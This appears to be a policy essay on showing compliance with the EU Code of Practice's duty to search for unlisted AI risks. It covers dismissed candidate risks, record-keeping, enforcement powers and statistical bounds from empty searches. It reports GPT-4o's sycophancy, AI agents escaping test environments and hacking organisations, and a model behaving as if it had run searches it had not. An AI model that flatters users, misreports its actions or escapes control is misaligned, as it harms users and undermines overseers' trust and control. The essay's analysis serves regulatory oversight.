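# Demonstrating compliance with a duty to search for unlisted AI risks

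## The duty to look for unlisted risks and why an empty result is hard to judge

Developers of the most capable AI models face a growing number of rules about severe risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. These rules often name the risks in advance, but some also require developers to search for serious risks that the rules do not name. One example is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which the European Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Compliance with a duty to search is hard to show when the search finds nothing, because a developer that barely looked can truthfully report the same result as one that looked carefully.

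### Developers, frameworks and lists

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Lawmakers identify these companies by the computing power they use in training. California's SB 53 applies the term to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that, 10^25 operations, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to bind only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years (opening statement, Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

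Twelve companies have published a safety framework, a policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Companies use various names for it, including "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy" (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A typical framework names a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards the company will apply when a model reaches it. The framework covers a company's models in general, but a company that signs the Code must also write a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models.

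A listed risk is one that a rule or a developer's own policy identifies in advance. The Code lists four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and has a domain for models that speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions. An unlisted risk is a serious risk that is not on any such list, so the developer must find it itself.

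Whether a risk counts as unlisted depends on the date. Google DeepMind's first framework, issued in May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, but not manipulation, according to the summary in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The Code listed manipulation in July 2025, and Google had listed it by September of that year. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), a company representative said Google had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. The listing dates do not mark when models began to pose the risk. All twelve policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contain a procedure for updates, through which an unlisted risk can be added if someone notices it first.

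### Why rule-makers add an open-ended search

California chose the simpler approach of using only a list. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. Harm that arises in any other way is excluded, however large it is. But developers know what they have to assess, and officials can go down the list and check that they did.

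The Code lists four risks and requires signatories to look for others across five broad types, including risks to public health, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. It mentions public mental health, for instance, only as an example of where to look.

The main argument for the addition is that AI developers may not get the chance to learn from accidents, which is largely how older high-risk industries such as aviation improved. Stelling and colleagues give two reasons: some harms could be irreversible or global in scale, and capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before anyone has built adequate safeguards. If so, it would be unwise to wait for the first disaster before extending the list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also repeats a warning from earlier work that catalogues of AI risks help reduce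 blind spots but may give a misleading sense of completeness.

Developers also have an incentive to concentrate on listed risks. When the first draft of the Code came out, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) asked the drafters to keep the list of risks non-exhaustive and predicted that developers would put the named risks first, since the Code requires them to. CDT thought the draft favoured theoretical safety risks over existing harms to fundamental rights, but its prediction applies to anything left off a list, and the published frameworks support it. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The median score for risk identification as a whole was 16%. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every point would have reached 47%. These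 scores measure written promises, and a company may well search harder than it has promised to.

Google's April 2026 framework, for example, covers risk identification in one paragraph. Google commits to considering a wide range of risks, drawing on its internal taxonomies, its staff's expertise and outside research, and to continuing to assess whether severe risks may arise outside its current four domains. The paragraph includes no timetable for this work and no rule for deciding when the company has looked enough.

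Nobody yet knows how to search well for unlisted AI risks. Safety engineers have long used structured methods in which a group works through a system part by part, asking what would happen if a flow stopped or a signal came late. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these methods were designed for bounded, predictable systems, and that existing techniques capture unknown risks poorly. Databases of past AI incidents are only a partial substitute. They rely largely on voluntary reports, so they over-represent whatever drew public attention, and they cannot contain a kind of harm that has never happened. Many harms also emerge only after other companies have built a model into their products and large numbers of people use it. The duty to search is still worth having, but a company's report that it looked and found nothing is weaker evidence than the same report from an aircraft inspector would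 be.

### Three explanations of an empty search

A search is empty if the developer accepts no new risk from it as serious enough to manage. The people searching may still have raised many candidate risks, which are possible risks that the developer later accepts or dismisses.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has two separate teams spend ten weeks searching for unlisted risks before it releases a new model. Team A raises 20 candidate risks and Team B raises 15. Ten appear on both lists, so there are 25 different candidates. Larkfield dismisses all 25 and reports no new risk.

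Perhaps there was nothing to find. The model poses no serious risk beyond the listed ones, and Larkfield was right to dismiss every candidate.

Perhaps a serious risk exists, but the search was too weak and neither team thought of it. Larkfield may have picked people with the wrong expertise, allowed ten weeks for a problem that needed thirty, or used the best available methods on a harm that no current method reveals before release. The relevant measure is the detection rate, the probability that a search finds a risk of a given kind if the risk exists. This rate can be low even when the search is conscientious.

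Or perhaps one of the 25 was real, and Larkfield dismissed it or left it out of the report. Larkfield may have honestly misjudged how likely the harm was, a manager with a launch date may have found the reassuring argument a little more convincing than it deserved, or someone may have deliberately concealed the risk.

The explanations can also overlap, since a company that misses one risk can wrongly dismiss another. Whichever is true, Larkfield can make the same statement in its Model Report, that it followed a structured process and identified no further systemic risks. It would help if Larkfield also handed over its 25 candidates with its reason for dismissing each, because an outside expert could then dispute some of those reasons. But the list can't include a risk that nobody raised, and a long list is weak evidence of a thorough search, because trivial candidates are easy to produce.

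A weak search and a dismissed concern can occur in the same launch, as they did when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The search was weak because no pre-launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the problem for some time and researchers at the company were working on related ones, such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers had also reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the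 good results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The case is an imperfect illustration because it concerned a product update, it came before the Code, and it is far from clear that the harm was serious enough to count as a systemic risk. It is useful because the fault came to light quickly. Many people encountered it at once, and the company could see within two days that something was wrong. If the harm had been slower or less visible, the launch file would have contained good test results, positive responses from the trial group and a few vague remarks from testers, and a reviewer reading it a month later would have had little reason to object.

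### Judging the outcome and judging the process

When a search finds no unlisted risks, a regulator can ask whether the developer missed one, to judge the outcome, or whether it searched well, to judge the process. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, because Larkfield might search very well and still miss a risk that no one could have foreseen, or search lazily and miss nothing because its model happens to be harmless.

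When a model is released, the regulator can usually judge a company's search for unlisted risks only by how it was done. Signatories to the Code normally deliver the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market, when few people outside the company have used the model and harms that depend on wide use have had no chance to appear. The regulator could commission its own search, and if that found a serious risk, it would show that the company's empty result was wrong. If it also found nothing, the same three explanations would remain possible, though officials would have somewhat better grounds for optimism. The public has even less information. As CSET points out, signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only under limited conditions, so independent researchers who might notice a gap may never see the full account.

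For companies that sign the Code, the European Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they adhere to it. Adherence is mostly a matter of process, which leaves room for a process audit, in which an outsider checks how a developer searched rather than whether its conclusion is true.

An incident can prove that a developer missed a risk, but a year without incidents is much weaker evidence that it missed nothing, since the harm may be slow or rare, or nobody may have traced it back to the model. Incidents also make risks look much easier to foresee than they were beforehand. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* described Commission plans for formal proceedings against both companies, after AI agents got out of test environments during the summer and hacked other organisations. People familiar with the matter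 told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Cyberattacks and loss of control are listed risks, so the case does not test the duty to search for unlisted ones, but it does illustrate the problem of hindsight. The Commission sent its questions in October, when everyone already knew what had gone wrong. To judge the companies' assessments fairly, officials would need records from the time showing what the companies knew and did before the summer.

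Judging by process has its own weakness, because box-ticking can look very much like diligence on paper. Box-ticking means producing the required documents without doing the search they are meant to show. Larkfield could appoint two teams, keep them working for ten weeks, and file both lists with a reason for every dismissal, all without seriously trying to find anything.

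## What the rules require a developer to do and record

A developer that signs the Code agrees to follow a set procedure for finding unlisted risks, describe that procedure to the AI Office and keep evidence of having followed it. The procedure is fairly specific about what to consider, but much vaguer about how thoroughly to search, and vaguer still about what a developer should record when it decides that a possible risk is not worth managing.

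### The steps of the search

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments, each with numbered measures, and the search is in Measure 2.1. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, a signatory first lists risks that could stem from the model and could be systemic, which roughly means large enough to affect the EU as a whole. It draws these from five broad types of risk, which are the three already mentioned plus safety and public security. It then analyses the characteristics of each risk and decides which are systemic risks that the model poses. Every signatory must also include the four listed risks, so a Model Report always contains at least those four, and only those four if the search finds no others.

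An appendix gives about a dozen examples, including major accidents, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and non-human welfare. Signatories agree to draw on these examples when they compile the list, so if Larkfield's two teams never discussed economic security, an official could fairly ask why. This is one of the few points on which someone could check a search against the Code item by item. The check is limited, because a developer could work through every example and still miss a kind of harm that nobody had written down.

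The signatory also has to consider information about the model and similar models, including reports of incidents and near misses, and any possible risk that the AI Office or its advisory panel of independent scientists tells it about. This gives the AI Office a simple way to improve every signatory's search at once, because it could send them all the same possible risk and ask how each of them handled it. The AI Office may not have the staff to do this. The experts who chaired the drafting warned in 2025 that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI, and they urged it to set up a foresight unit.

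The rest is information that is not tied to one model. Measure 3.1 lists eight examples of ways to gather it, and a signatory can choose among them: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, study of past incidents, forecasts of general trends, interviews or panels with experts, and surveys or consultations with lay people. The breadth and depth of the work should be appropriate for the systemic risk in question. That standard makes sense at the stage Measure 3.1 belongs to, when a developer is studying a risk it has already found. But Measure 2.1 also applies Measure 3.1 to the search for risks, and at the start of a search there is no risk yet by which to set the depth.

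### Grounds for dismissing a candidate

The next test for Larkfield's 25 candidates is partly legal. Under the Code, a systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its impact can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model.

Suppose one candidate risk is that lonely users will become dependent on the model for company. Larkfield could dismiss it because its staff studied the question and think the harm is unlikely. Or Larkfield could accept that the harm is real but dismiss it because much weaker models cause it too, so it isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities. The second reason may be legally correct, but it doesn't show how well Larkfield searched or how safe its model is. Larkfield could therefore report that it found no unlisted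 risks even though nobody disputes the harm, and an official who sees only that result can't tell whether the grounds for it were scientific or legal.

The Code weakens the case for dismissing a risk because evidence is missing. Its recitals, the introductory principles that guide its interpretation, apply the precautionary principle to risks for which scientific data are absent or poor. They also commit signatories to extrapolating from current adoption rates and research trends when identifying risks. So Larkfield should not drop the candidate merely because few people use its models for companionship today.

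Accepting a candidate risk creates much more work for a signatory than dismissing it. For each risk it identifies, the signatory has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, set criteria for an acceptable level of risk and keep monitoring after release. Dismissing a candidate takes one line in a spreadsheet. A reviewer should know that this gives developers an incentive to dismiss risks, though it doesn't show that they dismiss them for that reason.

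### Open-ended testing comes after the search

In open-ended testing, people explore a model without a fixed set of questions. This is probably the most direct way to find behaviour that nobody predicted. Measure 3.2 requires such testing to identify unexpected behaviours and emergent properties, but only to improve the developer's understanding of risks it has already identified. Larkfield must let testers explore freely how its model might contribute to a cyberattack, but no measure requires it to let them explore the model with no particular risk in mind.

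Some of what testers find can still inform the search. If Larkfield's cyber testers notice the model talking a user out of seeing friends, that is relevant information about the model, and Larkfield has to take it into account the next time it compiles its list. A developer that took the aims of the Code seriously would test broadly before settling the list, though it would not be required to.

The Code is far more demanding about evaluating a known risk than about looking for an unknown one:

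| | Searching for unlisted risks | Evaluating an identified risk |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | A structured process, with a free choice of ways to gather information | At least state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing |
| People | No stated qualifications | Technical skill and knowledge of the subject, shown for example by a PhD or three years of relevant work |
| Time | No figure | At least 20 business days, as an example of what is appropriate for most risks |
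| Outsiders | No requirement to involve independent evaluators | Independent external evaluators, with some exceptions |
| Contents of the Model Report | A description of the process and its results | All relevant results, the methods and scoring, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |

Evaluation is older and better understood than searching for unlisted risks, so the drafters could describe it in more detail. Even so, an official reading a Model Report will find plenty to check on biological weapons but not much on whether the company looked for other risks.

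### How hard a developer has to look

Measure 2.1 sets no minimum number of hours, people or methods for the search, and no rule for when a developer may stop searching. Elsewhere, the Code makes management responsible for overseeing the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to risk management. This includes resources for the search, but the Code gives no specific amounts.

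The requirements therefore depend heavily on a few general words. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what developers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and mitigate those risks at a given time. The state of the art goes beyond best practice, to the forefront of research, governance and technology.

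For most safety work, these definitions give an official a benchmark for judging a developer. If nine companies run a certain biology test and the tenth doesn't, the tenth would be expected to explain why. The definitions help less with unlisted risks. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies commit to almost nothing on identifying these risks, and a standard based on what developers usually do will be low when their usual practice is poor. A standard based on the state of the art avoids that problem, but it relies on methods that Ziosi and colleagues warned capture unknown risks poorly.

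It therefore matters whether a search must be state of the art or can be less demanding. The recitals support the stricter reading. In them, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk, and it is hard to see how a short literature review could do that for a risk nobody has thought of yet. Larkfield's lawyers would reply that the measures on testing, modelling and estimating risk all contain the phrase "state-of-the-art", while Measure 2.1 does not, and that the drafters must have intended the difference. The AI Office could answer that a signatory's safety framework must be state of the art and must describe how the company assesses risks, which the Code defines to include identifying them. The AI Office's argument is slightly stronger, but it relies on a general description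 in a framework, which falls short of setting a standard for a particular ten-week search.

Under the principle of proportionality, however, the degree of scrutiny and the level of detail in documents should be proportionate to the systemic risks. This is sensible for known risks, since a remote danger warrants less spending than a pressing one. For a search, it is nearly circular, because a developer can learn how large the unlisted risks are only by searching for them. A company that expects to find nothing could use that expectation to justify a light search, and then use the search's result to justify a thin record.

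Repeated assessments make up for some of this. A signatory must complete a full assessment, including the search, before it places a model on the market, and must reassess the risks if, for example, a serious incident undermines its earlier conclusions. For its most capable models, it must normally give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months. Larkfield might find a risk in autumn that it missed in spring, because many more people will have used the model by then. But signatories need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and a company that found nothing in spring may well think that its search is still appropriate in autumn.

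### What goes into the record

Measure 7.3 requires a signatory to describe in its Model Report its process for identifying risks of the five broad types, and to describe the results together with "any information relevant to understanding them". An official could argue that this phrase covers Larkfield's 25 dismissed candidates, since nobody can understand an empty result without knowing what the company considered. But the detailed list of contents that follows does not mention dismissed candidates, and requires a description and justification only for the systemic risks that the model poses. Larkfield could write two pages about its teams and its ten weeks, name no candidate, and still arguably comply.

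Measure 10.1 covers the evidence that a signatory keeps in house and gives to the AI Office on request. It first requires detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations. It then requires the signatory to retain documentation for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. After this retention requirement, the measure requires signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and "key decisions" that form part of risk assessment and mitigation. They must also keep track of their reasons for choosing a particular method if they rely on that method to show adherence.

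The Code does not define "key decision". The arguments are stronger for a reading that includes dismissals than for one limited to large choices, such as whether to release the model. In the last step of Measure 2.1, the company chooses which entries on its list are systemic risks, so each dismissal is a decision within the assessment. Signatories keep this information to show that they adhered to the Code, and a company with no record of its dismissals would struggle to show that it had carried out this step. The recitals also call for an interpretation that serves the purpose of assessing risk.

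Still, the word "key" has to exclude something. Larkfield should be able to explain why it dropped a candidate risk that could have killed thousands of people, or one its teams disagreed about. It probably doesn't need a written reason for every trivial suggestion. But Larkfield makes the first judgement about which suggestions were trivial, and an official would want to see any risk that it wrongly considered trivial.

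The ten-year rule probably does not cover most of the search record, because the retention sentence comes after the four detailed descriptions and before the paragraph on key decisions, which deals with information those descriptions leave out. By contrast, Measure 9.4 uses broader wording for serious incidents, requiring signatories to keep all relevant information gathered under that commitment for at least five years. The ten-year rule could still be read more broadly, because "documentation" is a general word and the title of the whole of Measure 10.1. On the narrower reading, records of key decisions have no fixed retention period, although the signatory must still be able to produce them on request. Records of model evaluations fall under the ten-year rule on either reading, so Larkfield might have to keep its test results until the late 2030s but have no fixed period for keeping the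 reasons for its 25 dismissals.

Signatories may also leave the evidence on key decisions scattered and compile it when the AI Office asks. This spares companies some pointless filing, but it makes the record less trustworthy. An honest employee who uses chat messages to reconstruct a two-year-old decision to dismiss a candidate risk will tend to remember it as better reasoned than it was. The recitals justify early record-keeping for serious incidents on the ground that relevant information may be lost or overwritten before anyone knows it matters. Information about a dismissed risk can be lost in the same way, but no recital applies this reasoning to it.

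### The binding Act behind the voluntary Code

The underlying duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they have signed the Code. Under the text hosted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that met such a standard would be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The Code offers less protection, because under its stated objectives, reproduced in the unofficial online edition *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In principle, Larkfield could follow every measure in the Code and still be in breach of the Act.

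A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents increased trust from the Commission as a benefit of signing. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that most leading companies have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta has not.

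A company that doesn't sign the Code still seems to have to search for unlisted risks. The list of four risks is in the Code, while the Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks in general. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that when enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's summary of the harms these providers must address also included threats to fundamental rights. A company like Meta could design its own method of looking for unlisted risks, which might be better than Measure 2.1. But it would have to persuade the Commission of that from scratch, and officials would very likely compare the method with the Code.

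### Powers and enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It says the AI Office prefers "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keeps its formal powers for cases where those dialogues are not enough.

Article 91 of the Act is the power that matters most for a search record. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* explains that the Commission may request the documents a provider has drawn up under the Act, or any additional information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. This would cover Larkfield's 25 candidates even if the Code did not require Larkfield to include them in its Model Report. The Commission can't, however, obtain notes that Larkfield never made or has since deleted. A company that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading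 answer, risks a fine under Article 101 of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. A developer may therefore be safer with an honest but poor record than with an impressive one written afterwards.

Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour) and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. Officials could therefore search a model again after its developer had found nothing, without the developer watching. The regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and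 gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One group concerned safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, concerned copyright and summaries of training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the reported topics of those requests as protecting models from theft, giving external evaluators access, following up on evaluators' recommendations and monitoring after release. The reported topics did not include how a company identifies unlisted risks, though officials may have raised it in the dialogues, which are private.

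The Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped agents, and Bloomberg's sources said that the decision to open formal proceedings could come in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission publicly says it has only requested information and is still assessing the replies. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts research activities and the incidents happened during testing. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

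The outcome will also affect searches for unlisted risks, because developers learn much of what they know about a new model from internal research before release. If the exemption is wide, the Commission may find it harder to fault a company for ignoring a warning at that stage. The Code would still require the company to complete its search before the model goes on the market and to take into account what its research had shown.

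Public guidance on how to search is scarce. The drafting chairs asked the AI Office to supplement the Code with continuing advice on how to comply. The closest public example comes from a meeting of the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office explained there how analysis of a model's use after release can contribute to risk assessment. This advice is useful for noticing a harm that has begun to appear, but it does not help a company decide whether ten weeks of searching before release was enough.

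The AI Office also has limited capacity to judge searches. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, with a request for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told her that officials should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She added that they should not ignore other dangers just because there had been no visible warning. Even her examples of neglected dangers, biological risks and loss of control, are on the Code's list.

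### American rules and the White House Accord

American rules require less. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, but it defines those risks by the closed set of routes to harm described earlier. A developer still has to do some searching within that set. For instance, it has to work out how a model acting without meaningful human oversight might commit theft on a billion-dollar scale, and it could find a way that nobody had described. If its staff found a grave harm outside the definition, such as widespread psychological dependence, the duty to assess catastrophic risks would not cover that harm.

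New York lawmakers have amended the state's RAISE Act to follow California's statute closely, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and adds no general duty to look for other kinds of harm.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The terms announced in December cover who will check those controls and include no duty to search for unlisted risks. The January standards could add that duty, and it would then apply to Meta, which has not signed the Code.

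## What a search that finds nothing can show, in theory

The Code has no rule for how much a search that finds nothing should reassure an official, but probability theory offers a short calculation. The result depends mostly on the search's detection rate, which developers seldom report.

### How far an empty search should lower suspicion

Suppose an official, before opening Larkfield's Model Report, thinks there is a 20% chance that the new model poses a serious unlisted risk. Among 100 developers in the same position, 20 would have a model with such a risk and 80 would not. If every search has a detection rate of 50%, 10 of the 20 find their risk and 10 miss it. If there are also no false alarms, the 80 developers without a risk all report nothing. The official then receives 90 empty reports, 10 of them from developers whose model has a serious unlisted risk. An empty report from Larkfield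 should therefore lower the official's estimate from 20% to 10 in 90, or about 11%.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the risk is present, and let d be the detection rate. A search can come up empty because the risk is present and the search misses it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because the risk is absent, which has probability 1 − p. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the risk is present despite the empty search:

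p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Detection rate | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 18% | 47% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

At a detection rate of 10%, finding nothing in ten weeks of work at Larkfield lowers the official's estimate only from 20% to 18%, which hardly justifies the salaries. At a detection rate of 90%, the estimate falls to about 2%, which is low enough for most purposes.

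The starting figure is a guess, and Larkfield would no doubt guess lower than the official. They can still agree on how much an empty search should lower the odds of a risk, because it multiplies those odds by 1 − d, whatever they were. At a detection rate (d) of 50%, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 8.

Larkfield's search also produces no finding if a team raises a real risk and a manager dismisses it, so the detection rate d has to cover both steps. If the teams have an 80% chance of raising a real risk, and Larkfield has a 60% chance of accepting it once they do, d is 48%. Larkfield could hire much better searchers and gain little if its managers kept dismissing the searchers' findings.

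The assumption of no false alarms matters less. If a developer accepted half of all real risks and also raised a false alarm half the time when there was no risk, a search that found nothing would not change the official's estimate of 20%. But accepting a risk is burdensome under the Code, so developers are probably more prone to dismissing real risks than to raising false alarms.

A harder problem is that no search has a single detection rate. The same ten-week search might give Larkfield a 90% chance of finding a new kind of fraud and almost no chance of noticing a slow harm to users' mental health. The rate also depends on the searchers' access and resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that testers who have little of either often miss bugs. Experiments with planted problems can measure d for some kinds of risk, but for the rest, d is as much a guess as p.

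### What a run of clean sessions can rule out

One part of a search is to run the model many times and look at what it does. If an unwanted behaviour never appears in n independent sessions, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the behaviour occurs in a share r of sessions, the chance that all n sessions miss it is (1 − r)^n. That chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

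Say Larkfield runs 3,000 sessions and the behaviour never appears. The upper bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the public holds a million sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 occurrences a day. To bring the bound down to one occurrence a day, Larkfield would need three million sessions in which the behaviour never appears.

Medical researchers use the same rule when a drug trial records no cases of some side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, regulators expect companies to use it, even though the result can be well above the true frequency of an effect that nobody has seen. Larkfield's 0.1% is also an upper bound, so it isn't a prediction of 1,000 incidents a day.

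*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any claim of zero events how thorough the detection methods were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions apply to Larkfield. If the software that grades its sessions detects only half of the occurrences, the bound doubles to 0.2%. And if a harm takes three months of daily use to develop, 3,000 one-hour sessions with new testers provide no evidence about it.

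*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete example of such a claim, from OpenAI. It describes a method that takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off before a reply, and has the new model write that reply. An automated audit then looks for misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has catalogued. For GPT-5.4, the team predicted before release that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. After release, they audited roughly 700,000 samples of real use and found no new kind.

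The rule of three would have given them a bound of about 0.0004%. Their threshold is nearly seven times higher for two reasons. They assumed that the audit reliably detects a new kind of behaviour only once it has appeared ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds, any of which might appear fewer than ten times by chance. At a million conversations a day, a behaviour just below the threshold could still occur almost 30 times.

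The weak point is the assumption that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for its sensitivity is "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit detected this behaviour in a simulated launch of that model. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. The sample also left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the model and conversations with attached files. Still, a reader can dispute each of these points, which would be impossible with only a statement that a search found nothing.

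This audit used conversations from after the launch. Before launch, a developer has only the simulation, which will usually miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a case. So d is at most 10% for that failure, and an official who began at 20% should end at 18%.

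### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Several research groups have tried to learn more from a small test, and much of this work starts from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that it refuses once has some probability, perhaps tiny, of working on another try. Jones and colleagues estimate that probability for every prompt in a test set and look at how it grows from, say, the worst 1 in 100 prompts to the worst 1 in 1,000. On a suitable scale, the most dangerous prompts fall close to a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest values and extend it to estimate the probability for the worst prompt in 100,000.

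They tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. But some misses were very large, and the average error across all the test sizes was a factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale. Underestimates matter most to a regulator because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

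Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more efficient way to measure the probability of any harmful answer to a given prompt. The method alters the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collects answers from the altered version, and weights each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. It matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

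Their results show how much a single try can miss. When the researchers sampled one answer to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Wording also mattered. For one hateful request, the model Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but an ordinary paraphrase raised the chance to 19%. A tester who had tried only the original wording would have had good reason to rule out that risk.

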